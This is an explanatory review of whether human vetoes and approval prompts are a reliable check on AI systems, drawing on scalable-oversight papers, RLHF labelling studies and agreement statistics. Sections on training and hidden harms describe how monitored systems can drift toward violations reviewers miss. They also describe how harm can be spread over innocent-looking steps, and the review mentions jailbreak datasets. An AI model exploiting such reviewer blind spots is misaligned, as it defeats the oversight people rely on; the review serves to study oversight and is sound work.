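# Whether human vetoes of rule violations are a reliable safety signal for AI systems

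## What the claim about human vetoes says, and how it can be tested

Developers of AI systems rely on people to judge what those systems produce. During training, the system learns from these judgments what to do more of and what to avoid. Once the system is in use, a person reads a reply or a proposed action and decides whether to allow it. Both uses depend on the judge being able to tell good from bad, which becomes doubtful when the system is better at the task than the judge. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the skills a task requires.

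People who cannot say which of two expert outputs is better may still be able to say that one of them breaks a clear rule, so a common fallback is to ask them that easier question. A violation is any output or action that breaks a written rule about what the system must not do, whether or not anyone notices. A reviewer, who may be a hired annotator, a content moderator or the user, flags whatever seems to break the rule. A flag that blocks the output or penalises it in training is a veto, and a decision not to veto is a pass. If people's vetoes stayed reliable while their rankings failed, people would keep some control over systems far more skilled than themselves. Evidence on whether vetoes do stay reliable comes partly from AI laboratories and partly from older fields such as content moderation and the psychology of rare-event detection.

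### Why rejecting looks easier than ranking

To rank two or more outputs, a person must judge which is better, taking into account everything that matters about them. Bowman and colleagues gave five non-specialists a hundred exam questions, many of which required specialised knowledge. Four of the five averaged 57% without help. The researchers excluded the fifth, who scored 84%, because the experiment needed people who lacked the knowledge. People who score around 57% have little basis for choosing between two expert answers. The researchers chose the task because they expected laypeople to struggle with it, so the figure illustrates the problem but doesn't measure how common it is.

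The kind of task also affects how hard it is to judge. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written at the UK's AI Security Institute, separates crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where no clear criteria exist. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus, though few could write down how they know. On others, such as deciding what a pile of experiments implies about the safety of the next model, the paper argues that human judgment is systematically flawed. Systematic errors all lean the same way, so they do not cancel out when more people give their opinion.

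The hope behind the veto is that a clear violation resembles the bus. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical version of this hope for reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a system (the "agent") learns by trial and error to collect reward. In it, a supervisor estimates how good each available action is, with an error of at most β, and blocks every action whose estimated value is more than 2β below the highest estimate. The best action is never blocked, because its own estimate can be at most β too low and any other action's at most β too high. Any action that isn't blocked is at most 4β worse than the best. For example, if the estimates can be off by 5 points, the supervisor blocks every action that looks more than 10 points worse than the top choice, and the remaining actions are all within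 20 points of the best. The supervisor may still not know which of the remaining actions is best.

The guarantee requires the bound β to hold for every action, including those the supervisor has never seen. If a single disastrous action looks harmless to the supervisor, β is so large that the guarantee, though still true, is useless. A person can therefore be roughly right about nearly every action and still be no safeguard, if the exceptions are the actions that do the damage.

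A more recent argument, made by Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, starts from the division of knowledge among experts. A cardiologist who cannot name a patient's disease may still be able to say with confidence that it is not a heart disease. The paper shows how to grade an AI system using such rejections. Each multiple-choice question with K options goes to a specialist in one randomly chosen option, who says only whether that option is the answer. If q is the share of questions with a rejected option on which the system avoided that option, its estimated accuracy is (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and a q of 90%, the estimate is 70%.

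Rejections are weaker evidence than answers. Yin and colleagues calculate that, in this example, it takes almost four times as many rejections as answers to reach the same precision. The method also assumes that every rejection is correct. Because the formula multiplies q by K − 1, an error of one percentage point in q becomes an error of three points in the estimate. Yin and colleagues study wrong answers rather than broken rules, but they rely on the same asymmetry that makes vetoes attractive.

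### Where the idea comes from

*Learning with Catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) contains an early version of the claim and the main objection to it. It defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once, and separates it from reward, which measures how well the system does its job. Training relies on an "oracle", such as a quality-assurance analyst, that can look at a record of the system's behaviour and say whether it is catastrophic. The oracle is available only in training, because live use leaves no time to wait for a verdict. Christiano accepts a human oracle for weak systems but rejects one for powerful systems, whose catastrophic actions might look inoffensive to a human judge. He argues that the judge should instead be a team of people and AI that is more competent than the system in training.

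In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues had a person watch an agent learn Atari games and block its worst moves. They distinguish merely suboptimal actions from catastrophic ones, which the human overseer finds unacceptable under any circumstances, even at the start of training. Most later versions of the claim echo this distinction. For a car learning to drive, going too slowly is suboptimal, while hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic. They deliberately give no formal definition of catastrophe and let the overseer decide which actions qualify. They say the overseer needs no skill at the game.

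Saunders and colleagues limit that last point to "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which a correction at the last moment can still avert. Later uses of the idea tend to omit this condition. Losing a point in the video game Pong is often not locally avoidable, since the decisive mistake may lie hundreds of frames back, and preventing it takes a much better understanding of the game. An unskilled veto therefore works, if it works, where the harm soon follows the action that causes it. Their claim doesn't cover an agent that sets up a bad outcome over many innocent-looking steps.

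The separation of usefulness from catastrophe still appears in theoretical work. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes an AI engineering assistant together with a "catastrophe detector" that checks each suggestion for large-scale harm. This toy example assumes that the detector is reasonably likely to miss no catastrophe, and that developers can find an assistant that is useful yet never sets it off. These assumptions don't imply that a human reviewer would be a good detector.

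Meanwhile, a practical version developed in chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare replies, a second model (the reward or preference model) learns to predict their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the second model scores highly. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic collected judgments of helpfulness and harm separately because the two conflict. A preference model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at predicting the other. The workers judging harm chose the more harmful of two replies, so they were still ranking, and the researchers mostly let them interpret "harmful" for themselves, without a written rule. The work is therefore only partly a precedent for safety flags, though people sometimes cite it as one.

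*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) sets out 23 short rules for Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot, including bans on threatening statements and financial advice. In one task, each participant saw a single rule, tried to talk Sparrow into breaking it, and then recorded whether it had. Other tasks collected ordinary preferences between replies. The rule-breaking task is close to a pure veto because it asked for a yes-or-no answer about one rule. Even so, the paper reports that raters did not always agree, partly because some requirements were ambiguous.

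Dai, Pan and colleagues at Peking University combined both formats in *Safe RLHF* (2023). Annotators marked a reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of replies separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a full and well-organised answer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness. The researchers then trained the chatbot to be as helpful as possible subject to a limit on harm. In principle this limit works like a veto, because no amount of helpfulness can justify exceeding it. In practice they could not enforce the limit on every reply and applied it to the average instead, so many very safe replies can make up for an occasional harmful one.

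Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) used human feedback to judge helpfulness but had an AI model judge harm. This choice is weak evidence against the claim that people are most dependable when they reject clear violations. If the claim were true, one might have expected people to judge harm and the model to judge helpfulness, but cost alone could explain the choice.

Most users today encounter the human veto as an approval prompt. AI agents now run commands, edit files and deploy code, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) describes the standard safeguard as a gate where risky actions pause until a person approves or rejects them. A veto here stops one specific action. The person deciding may have no written rule to consult, and will often be the same person who wants the task done.

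None of these authors claims that people can reliably veto whatever violations a more capable system might commit. Christiano denies it outright, and Saunders and colleagues limit their claim to a certain kind of harm. The general claim combines their statements into a stronger one, so it helps to write out its assumptions.

### The argument in five premises

Human vetoes are a reliable safety signal for systems that outgrow their reviewers if all of the following hold:

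1. Reviewers draw the line in the same place.
2. They notice a violation amid routine work.
3. The violation shows in the material they review.
4. Training does not shape the system to produce the violations they miss.
5. Adding, choosing or assisting reviewers can repair the errors that remain.

Reviewers must first agree on what counts as a violation, because otherwise the word has no fixed meaning. A system trained on conflicting vetoes learns some blend of its reviewers' opinions. Every rule has borderline cases on which careful reviewers who know the rule still disagree. To measure what share of the work these cases make up, researchers give the same items to several people and compare their verdicts.

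A reviewer who understands a rule, and would recognise a violation at once if someone pointed to it, may still approve one through inattention when it is the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. In a test of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code that the software developer Simon Willison describes, only 13.6% of 1,053 paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. Experimenters usually measure attention with planted test items, which are known violations slipped into the reviewer's normal work.

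Even a tireless reviewer cannot reject a violation they are not shown. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the simple case of a user who approves an agent's high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in a low-level argument, one of the values the agent later passes to a tool. Christiano worries about a harder case, in which the judge sees the whole record and the harm is still not visible. Comparing reviewers who get the summary with reviewers who get the full log can at least reveal the simpler failure.

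The premise about training does not require the system to have any ill intent. Bowkis and colleagues argue that when developers optimise a system for human approval, its remaining errors concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They are writing about AI-written safety research, but the same mechanism applies to vetoes. Training penalises only the violations that somebody notices, so the system can drift towards violations that earn reward and go unnoticed. If this is right, the same reviewers will miss a larger share of violations after training than a miss rate measured beforehand would suggest.

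The last premise is that failures can be repaired, but how much a repair helps depends on which of the other premises has failed. A second reviewer helps if the first was tired, but adds very little if both have the same blind spot or are looking at the same uninformative summary. There is some evidence that assistance helps. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an unreliable AI assistant scored up to 36 percentage points higher than they did unaided. However, those were multiple-choice questions with one right answer, and the assistant had no stake in what the person concluded.

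Some of these failures are also easier for the people running the system to detect than others. They can detect disagreement by giving two reviewers the same item, and inattention by planting test items. But when violations are hidden from reviewers, or when training has favoured violations that reviewers don't notice, the reviewers' records look excellent because nobody labelled the missed cases as violations.

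### What a veto and a pass are worth

Testing the claim requires three rates. The miss rate is the share of violations that reviewers pass. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that they flag. The base rate is the share of all reviewed items that are violations. Suppose 50 of 10,000 outputs are violations, a base rate of 0.5%, and a reviewer catches 80% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs.

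| | Vetoed | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless outputs | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

The reviewer makes 40 correct vetoes and 199 mistaken ones, so only about one veto in six is right. The reviewer judges well, wrongly vetoing just 2% of harmless material, but there is so much harmless material that these mistakes outnumber the correct vetoes. Anyone who trains a system on these vetoes, or answers complaints from users whose requests they block, is therefore dealing mostly with errors.

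Raising the threshold, the amount of evidence the reviewer wants before flagging an output, would reduce mistaken vetoes but increase misses. Lowering it would do the reverse. If a more suspicious reviewer caught 90% of the violations and wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless outputs, misses would fall from 10 to 5 and mistaken vetoes would rise from 199 to 995. Saunders and colleagues made this trade for the automated blocker that replaced their human overseer, accepting false alarms to avoid misses. Changing the threshold doesn't change how well the reviewer can tell violations from harmless outputs, only which errors are more common, so a miss rate is hard to interpret without its false-alarm rate.

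All of these rates presuppose that somebody knows which items really are violations. Often nobody does, and researchers fall back on how far reviewers agree with one another. Raw agreement misleads when violations are rare, because two people who pass nearly everything will agree nearly always. The standard correction is kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

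Chance agreement is how often two reviewers would agree if each flagged actions at random, at their usual rate. Kappa is 0 at that level and 1 when they agree on everything. Turan had reviewers label as risky or not 125 agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. The reviewers' kappa was 0.52 (in the variant for more than two reviewers), which Turan calls moderate.

When violations are rare, vetoes can be useful even if kappa is low. Two reviewers with the error rates from the example, whose mistakes are independent, would agree on about 95.9% of outputs. But each flags 2.39% of outputs, and random flagging at that rate would already produce agreement on about 95.3%. Kappa is therefore only about 0.13, although each reviewer catches four in five violations. A high kappa also doesn't prove that reviewers are accurate, since two people who overlook the same violations agree perfectly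 about them.

For safety, the more important question is what a pass is worth, because passed outputs are the ones that reach the world. The measure is a ratio:

P(pass given violation) / P(pass given harmless)

In the example, this ratio is 0.20 / 0.98, or about 0.20. Multiplying the odds of a violation before review by this ratio gives the odds after a pass. The odds were 50 to 9,950 before review and are 10 to 9,751 after a pass, so the chance that an output is a violation falls from 0.5% to about 0.1%. A smaller ratio makes a pass stronger evidence that the output is harmless. At a ratio of 1, a pass provides no information, because the reviewer passes violations at the same rate as harmless outputs.

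The ratio depends on the mix of violations as well as on the reviewer, so it can change even if the reviewer does not. Suppose that half of the 50 violations leave no trace in what the reviewer sees. The reviewer still catches 80% of the 25 visible violations and passes 5. The 25 hidden ones look like everything else, so the reviewer passes 98% of them, or about 24.5. The ratio rises to about 0.60, and the chance of a violation after a pass is about 0.3%, three times what the miss rate for visible violations would suggest. A planted-item test that used only visible violations would still show a miss rate of 20%.

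## Whether people agree more on yes-or-no flags than on rankings

The case for vetoes depends on people agreeing about which outputs break a rule even when they disagree about which of two outputs is better. In several well-known studies, people comparing AI outputs agree between 63% and 77% of the time, while people labelling outputs as safe or unsafe sometimes agree on more than 90%. These percentages seem to support the case for vetoes, but they are not comparable, partly because violations are often rare and partly because people in the studies were asked about different things.

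### How far people agree on rankings

The usual reference point is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human rankings. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors, who ranked four to nine replies to each prompt. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group, who had taken no screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. Two people choosing at random between two replies would agree half the time, so 72.6% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45, a little less than halfway from chance to complete agreement.

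Other projects report similar or lower agreement. Ouyang and colleagues cite 73% agreement among researchers who compared summaries in an earlier project. *Tailoring Vaccine Messaging with Common-Ground Opinions* (Stureborg, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists 63% for Bai and colleagues' work at Anthropic.

Experts also disagree when the question is hard enough. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked ten AI safety researchers to score AI-written research proposals from 1 to 5, and inferred from the scores which of two proposals each researcher preferred. At first these preferences agreed only 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement with researchers outside the pair rose to 68%, but only for judgments the researcher then reported making with strong confidence, which were fewer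 than a fifth of the comparisons. For every other combination of confidence and stage, agreement was between 42% and 59%.

The headline figure of 77% comes from an even narrower set of 92 pairs, in which a confident researcher had also scored the two proposals at least two points apart. To estimate agreement, Baig and colleagues drew each proposal's score from a researcher in the other discussion pair and checked whether the same proposal scored higher. A more conventional measure, which requires one other researcher to have scored both proposals, gives 83% but covers only 50 of the 92 pairs.

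The claim about vetoes concerns clear violations, so it is unfair to compare agreement on them with agreement on all preferences, including nearly even ones. Agreement on rankings also rises when researchers keep only clear preferences.

Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. Different expectations, for instance about how well a technique would generalise, accounted for 23%, and different weightings of importance, tractability and novelty for 21%. In another 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. Asking whether an output breaks a rule should remove disagreements about weighting, because the reviewer no longer has to combine several qualities into one judgment. It does not prevent misreading, or disagreements about expectations when the rule depends on what will happen next.

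Answering a yes-or-no flag can still involve predicting consequences, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT. Besides ranking replies, the contractors answered yes-or-no questions about each one, and early in the project they recorded whether a reply was "potentially harmful". Ouyang and colleagues dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would use the reply. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a reply denigrated a protected class or contained violent content.

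### Agreement about harm

Higher agreement on harmlessness than on helpfulness, a widely used comparison, doesn't by itself show that people agree more on flags than on rankings. *RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for the reward models used in chatbot training, reports that annotators agreed on 70% of judgments about helpfulness and 86% of judgments about harmlessness. Both figures come from pairwise choices, in which three annotators each had to pick one of two replies, with no ties allowed. In some harmlessness pairs neither reply was harmful, and the annotators still had to choose the better one.

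The 16-point gap therefore suggests that people agree more about harm than about helpfulness. It isn't evidence that a yes-or-no format improves agreement, since neither group of judgments used one.

Another result in the same paper better fits the idea that people agree more on violations than on rankings. Zhou and colleagues compared human choices with GPT-4's, both on their own pairs and on pairs from RewardBench, an older benchmark whose safety pairs set a refusal against a harmful reply. On helpfulness, GPT-4 matched people about equally often on the two benchmarks (75.4% and 74.8%). On harmlessness, it matched them on 78.0% of the new pairs and 89.1% of the RewardBench pairs. Judges apparently agree more when one reply is harmful and the other plainly isn't. But they were still ranking replies, so the higher agreement comes from the clarity of the cases rather than from a yes-or-no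 format.

### What rare violations do to agreement rates

Agreement on flags can also appear high simply because flags are rare. If two reviewers each flag 2% of items at random, both pass an item 0.98 × 0.98 of the time and both flag it 0.02 × 0.02 of the time, so they agree on about 96% of items. If they instead read the items and each flag 20 out of 1,000, with 10 flags in common, they agree on the 10 items both flagged and the 970 both passed, or 98%.

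| Case | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each reviewer flags 2% at random | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0 |
| Each flags 20 of 1,000, with 10 in common | 98.0% | 96.1% | 0.49 |
| Choices between two replies, as for InstructGPT | 72.6% | 50.0% | 0.45 |

After correcting for chance, an agreement rate of 98% on flags is hardly better than one of 72.6% on rankings. When one reviewer flags an item, the other passes it half the time.

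The same effect appears in real safety labels. *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of the same name, in which AI models debate whether a reply violates a written policy. For the test, three people labelled replies as safe or unsafe under a policy from MLCommons, an industry consortium. Most of the replies came from jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and each set of replies is named after the method that produced it. The table below shows three especially instructive sets out of the nine. Its last two columns follow from the first two if all three people labelled every reply.

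| Set of 100 replies | All three agreed | Kappa | Share of labels of the rarer kind | Chance that another annotator repeats a rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | 92% | 0.53 | 6% | 56% |
| PAIR | 93% | 0.89 | 32% | 93% |
| Puzzler | 64% | 0.48 | 35% | 66% |

Annotators were unanimous almost equally often on DAN and PAIR, but the kappas differ widely. About 94% of the DAN labels were the same, so most of the unanimity there was likely even by chance. When one annotator chose the rarer label, another also chose it only slightly more than half the time. In PAIR, where both labels were common, this figure was 93%.

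Kappa can also be misleading. Puzzler and DAN have similar kappas, but the annotators disagreed on 36 of the Puzzler replies and only 8 of the DAN replies. Puzzler attacks use implicit clues instead of open requests, which may make the replies harder to classify.

Two other sets have a reported kappa of 1.000. The accuracy scores elsewhere in the paper imply that all the replies in one set were safe and all those in the other were unsafe. If everyone gives every item the same label, chance agreement is also 100% and the formula for kappa becomes 0/0, so the value of 1 is only a convention. Without these two sets, the average kappa falls from 0.786 to about 0.72.

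Kappa also depends on the base rate. The two independent reviewers in the earlier example had a kappa of about 0.13 when 0.5% of items were violations, but it would be about 0.63 if half the items were. Comparing 0.49 for flags with 0.45 for rankings therefore corrects for chance agreement but not for the effect of the base rate. A fair test would give the same items to the same or similar people in both formats, and avoid sets in which one answer is very rare.

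### Studies that compare the formats directly

In a small study that roughly tests this, people agreed more on yes-or-no labels than on preferences. *AttuneBench* (2026), which evaluates the emotional intelligence of chatbots, had three people give both a binary label and a preference between two options. On average, they agreed on 74.6% of the binary labels and 57.6% of the preferences. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, ranged from 0.38 to 0.51 for the binary labels and from −0.02 to 0.23 for the preferences. Two of the three people agreed on preferences no more often than expected by chance, but had a kappa of 0.38 on the binary labels.

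The base rate cannot explain this result, because chance agreement on the binary label was only 52% to 58%. The study's main weaknesses are that it had just three annotators and that its subject was emotional intelligence, so it doesn't test whether people agree about safety-rule violations.

By contrast, several studies have found that people are more consistent when they compare two items than when they judge each item alone. Stureborg and colleagues asked crowd workers how well chatbot replies to worries about vaccines were tailored to a reader's opinions. Some workers scored each reply from 1 to 5, while others said which of two replies was better or called them equal. Agreement was 57.3% for the direct comparisons and 44.2% for preferences derived from the scores, partly because scoring produced more ties (19.5% of pairs, against 8.5%). Correcting for chance, assuming either reply was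 equally likely to win, gives kappas of about 0.26 for the comparisons and 0.13 for the scores.

Agreement was poor in both formats, and it depended at least as much on who did the work as on the format. When Stureborg and colleagues invited back only the most accurate 8% of their workers, agreement on comparisons rose to 73.2%.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 15 art experts judged 150 Chinese paintings on five qualities, such as composition and brush technique. Every expert both rated paintings from 1 to 5 and compared them in pairs, which controls for differences between people. The researchers turned each expert's answers into an ordering of the paintings and measured how similar the orderings were, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical orderings. Agreement was 0.795 for pairwise comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. The comparisons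 produced more judgments per painting, but agreement was still higher for comparisons when the researchers equalised the number of judgments. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judging image captions also agreed more often on comparisons than on direct ratings.

These studies count against the general idea that judging one item is easier than comparing two, but they test graded scores rather than flags. Zhao and colleagues explain that people use numerical scales differently. One expert may give a painting a 3 and another may give it a 4, even if both rank the paintings in the same order. On a five-point scale, each person must decide where to place four boundaries, and the labels rarely make clear where they belong. A flag has only one boundary, and a written rule is meant to show everyone where it is.

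But the problem remains even with a single boundary. Suppose two reviewers put 100 replies in the same order from most to least harmful, but the stricter one flags the worst 15 and the other flags the worst 5. They disagree about 10 flags, and their kappa on the flags is only about 0.46. These reviewers differ only in where they set the threshold, and detailed guidelines can reduce that kind of disagreement.

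Flags produce more agreement than rankings when two reviewers agree on exactly which replies break the rule but order the acceptable ones by taste. Their flags will match perfectly, but many of their rankings won't. Which format produces more agreement therefore depends on whether people differ more about where to draw the line or about what makes one acceptable output better than another.

Zhao and colleagues cite research on machine translation by Song and others, in which people who compared translations side by side agreed more than people who marked the errors in each one. This is harder for defenders of flags to dismiss than a comparison with scoring, because marking errors, like flagging, involves looking for specific faults. The match is only partial, since a translation can contain many errors and some will be matters of style.

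Clear instructions can also make comparisons more consistent. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs using four fixed criteria. They could prefer either side or choose between two kinds of tie. All three gave the same answer on 70 pairs. Their kappa was 0.71, higher than for two of CourtGuard's nine sets of yes-or-no labels. Rankings therefore don't have to produce low agreement. Much of the disagreement may come from asking people which output is "better" without giving them criteria.

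The number of available answers can distort comparisons of agreement, since more answers leave more room to disagree. Rizvi (2025) accounted for this in a study of anti-autistic language in *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*. Annotators used several labelling schemes, some finer than others, and Rizvi converted all the results to "ableist" or "not ableist" before comparing agreement. Rizvi also measured how consistently annotators agreed with themselves and took the scores as evidence that the task was difficult. If people label the same sentence differently on different occasions, we should expect some disagreement between them even when they share the same views.

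### Why agreement does not establish correctness

Even a fair comparison of agreement rates would not show whether the reviewers were right. When two reviewers disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a correct answer, one of them must be wrong, so the number of disagreements is the minimum number of errors between them. They may also both be wrong about any of the items they agree on, so high agreement doesn't show that they made few errors.

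The two reviewers in the earlier example each flagged 20 of 1,000 items and had 10 flags in common, so they flagged 30 different items between them. Their agreement rate is 98% and their kappa is 0.49 in all of the following cases.

| Which items are violations | Number of violations | Caught by each reviewer | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 that both flagged | 10 | 10 | 0% |
| All 30 that either flagged | 30 | 20 | 33% |
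| Those 30 and 50 that neither flagged | 80 | 20 | 75% |

In the first case, each reviewer catches every violation but raises 10 false alarms. In the last case, every flag is correct, but each reviewer misses three quarters of the violations. Agreement statistics can't distinguish between these cases because they count an item that both reviewers wrongly passed the same way as one they rightly passed.

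Baig and colleagues acknowledge that on tasks as hard to verify as judging research proposals, human judgment has to serve as the correct answer, so they look for cases where people agree. An AI model whose judgments differed from the researchers' for good reasons would lose marks. Suleymanov and colleagues likewise score automated safety judges against the majority vote of three annotators. If most of the annotators missed the same harm, a system that detected it would appear to raise a false alarm.

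Shared instructions can increase agreement without making anyone more accurate. For each prompt, the annotators for *RMB* received AI-written lists of key features and chose the five they considered most important before comparing the replies. This probably helped them apply similar standards. But if the lists left out a serious harm, the annotators would have been more likely to all overlook it, and their agreement would have been just as high.

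## Clear and borderline cases under a written rule

The argument for vetoes rests on the premise that reviewers agree on which outputs violate a rule. How often they agree depends on how much the rule settles in advance and how many outputs are borderline.

### What detailed guidelines change

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) explains that people collect labels for different reasons. A researcher studying what people find hateful should ask annotators for their own opinions and treat disagreement as a finding. A company enforcing a standard should ask annotators to set their opinions aside and apply the standard as written. Disagreement then means that someone has misapplied the standard or that its text is inadequate. Vetoes enforce a standard, so they need the second kind of label.

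To compare the approaches, Röttger and colleagues recruited 60 people in the UK through an online marketplace for small jobs and randomly assigned them to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, in the same order. The first group said whether they personally felt each post was hateful. The second group said whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, and had detailed guidelines to consult. The third, a control group, answered the same question as the second but had only a one-sentence definition of hate speech as abusive speech that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

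| What the group received | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for personal opinions | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

People given the short definition agreed with each other no more than people asked for their opinions. The two groups, neither of which had guidelines, also didn't differ systematically in which posts their members disagreed on. Röttger and colleagues therefore conclude that people given a rule with little detail tend to rely on their own views.

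The posts were deliberately difficult. Three earlier annotators, working from a brief definition, had split two to one on every post, with the majority calling half of the posts hateful and half not. Most of the posts stopped being borderline once people had fuller guidelines. Whether a case is borderline therefore depends partly on the rule, and a better-written rule can settle many cases that look like matters of taste.

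The comparison is weakened because the group with guidelines also read a sentence asking them to judge objectively and disregard their feelings. The control group's instructions, as the paper prints them, lack that sentence. Such a request can affect judgments by itself. In experiments with 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, Ori Katz of Bar-Ilan University found that sympathy for one side swayed people less when they were told to apply a law's plain meaning. A single sentence probably can't explain a rise in kappa from 0.15 to 0.78, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of the guidelines.

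A written rule also gives people wording they can agree on. In *Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (2022), Hannikainen, Tobia and colleagues found that people in many countries tend to follow a rule's letter over its spirit when deciding which acts break it. In one experiment, pairs of players followed the literal meaning more closely when they had an incentive to reach the same verdict without communicating. The researchers suggest that when people disagree morally about a rule's purpose, its wording is the only thing they can expect to agree on.

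Detailed guidelines are hard to write, however. The writer needs to know both the subject and the material, and cannot foresee every case. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports that the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky has about 3,000 words and Meta's has 26,000. A trained moderator may learn a text of that length, but a user who answers an approval prompt from an AI agent will usually have no written guidelines, like the people whom Röttger and colleagues asked for their opinions.

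### How agreement changes near the line

How often people disagree about a rule depends heavily on which cases they see. *Why it's impossible to agree on what's allowed* describes an online game by David Turner in which players decide what breaks the rule "no vehicles in the park". They cannot agree, even with instructions for interpreting the rule. But a game's designer can choose awkward cases, so the players' disagreements don't show how often a real park-keeper would face one.

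In *BABELSAFE*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used AI models to build a multilingual test set. The models extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources, such as the EU AI Act, and wrote material that follows or breaks those rules in 13 language settings. Seed queries are the basic examples. Refined queries disguise the same violation as a professional or bureaucratic request, or mention something harmful for a legitimate purpose. Attack-enhanced queries add text meant to fool automated filters. The responses are deliberately close to the boundary between safe and unsafe. Unsafe ones avoid openly malicious wording, while many of the safe ones appear to go along with a harmful request before steering away from it.

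For each language and type of item, ten speakers of the language judged 20 items against the relevant rule, so each percentage below covers 260 items and 2,600 judgments.

| Type of item | Judgments that match the dataset's label |
|---|---|
| Seed queries | 88.1% |
| Refined queries | 82.8% |
| Attack-enhanced queries | 82.8% |
| Responses near the boundary | 72.6% |

Random guessing would match half the labels. The people judging responses beat guessing by less than half as much as a perfect judge would, though they had the rule in front of them and only one question to answer.

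The dataset's labels came from five AI models, and the researchers kept an item only if at least four of them agreed. The table therefore compares people with AI models, not with each other. The annotators also disagreed among themselves, so the mismatches can't all be cases where people agreed that the AI label was wrong. A majority of the ten annotators matched the label on 82.7% of responses, about ten points more than individuals did, and the two figures would be the same if all ten had always agreed. Part of the drop from queries to responses may have nothing to do with closeness to the boundary, because a long answer gives a reader more to misjudge.

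Majumdar and colleagues' benchmark, ModerationBench, compares the judgements of two of the researchers, who independently labelled every post in four sets of 1,000 Bluesky posts as safe or unsafe. One set comes from verified organisations such as universities and news media, and another is a random sample of the network. The moderated set consists of posts that Bluesky's moderation service had labelled, spread evenly over nine kinds of harm. The near-moderated set consists of posts that closely resemble those but have no such label.

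| Set of 1,000 posts | Unsafe in the final labels | Disagreements | Estimated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (organisations) | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Random | 27 | 31 | 0.41 |
| Near-moderated | 346 | 120 | 0.73 |
| Moderated | 837 | 163 | 0.40 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes each person flagged about as many posts as are flagged in the final labels. Majumdar and colleagues report a kappa of 0.813 for all 4,000 posts together, which is higher than the estimate for any single set. Pooling the sets raises kappa because it adds easy distinctions that rarely make up a reviewer's real work, such as judging a university's announcement safer than a post Bluesky has already labelled as pornography.

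The random posts best resemble ordinary traffic, and the two researchers disagreed on only 3.1% of them. But those 31 disagreements outnumber the 27 posts that were finally labeled unsafe. Borderline cases can therefore be a tiny share of what a reviewer sees and still a large share of what the reviewer might veto.

The near-moderated set drew fewer disagreements than the moderated one, although the researchers built it to catch harmful posts that moderation had missed. The kind of rule seems to explain this better than how close a post was to the rule's boundary. Most disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, which made up a third of the moderated set. Bluesky leaves these categories to human moderators but automates others, such as nudity.

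These were also favourable conditions for agreement. The two researchers had first labelled 100 posts as a pilot, discussed their differences and written a shared codebook, which they refined after the random set. Even they agreed little on highly contested posts. When they chose the better decision for moderated posts that two AI models had labelled differently, their kappa was 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision in only 40% of cases, though they could also answer "both" or "neither".

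*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) found no clear drop in agreement between experts on borderline cases. Two experts labelled the actions of AI agents that operate phones as safe, unsafe or merely incompetent. The 95% confidence interval for kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.685 to 0.866 on 158 representative cases and 0.570 to 0.910 on 40 borderline ones. The intervals overlap, but 40 cases are too few to rule out a substantial difference.

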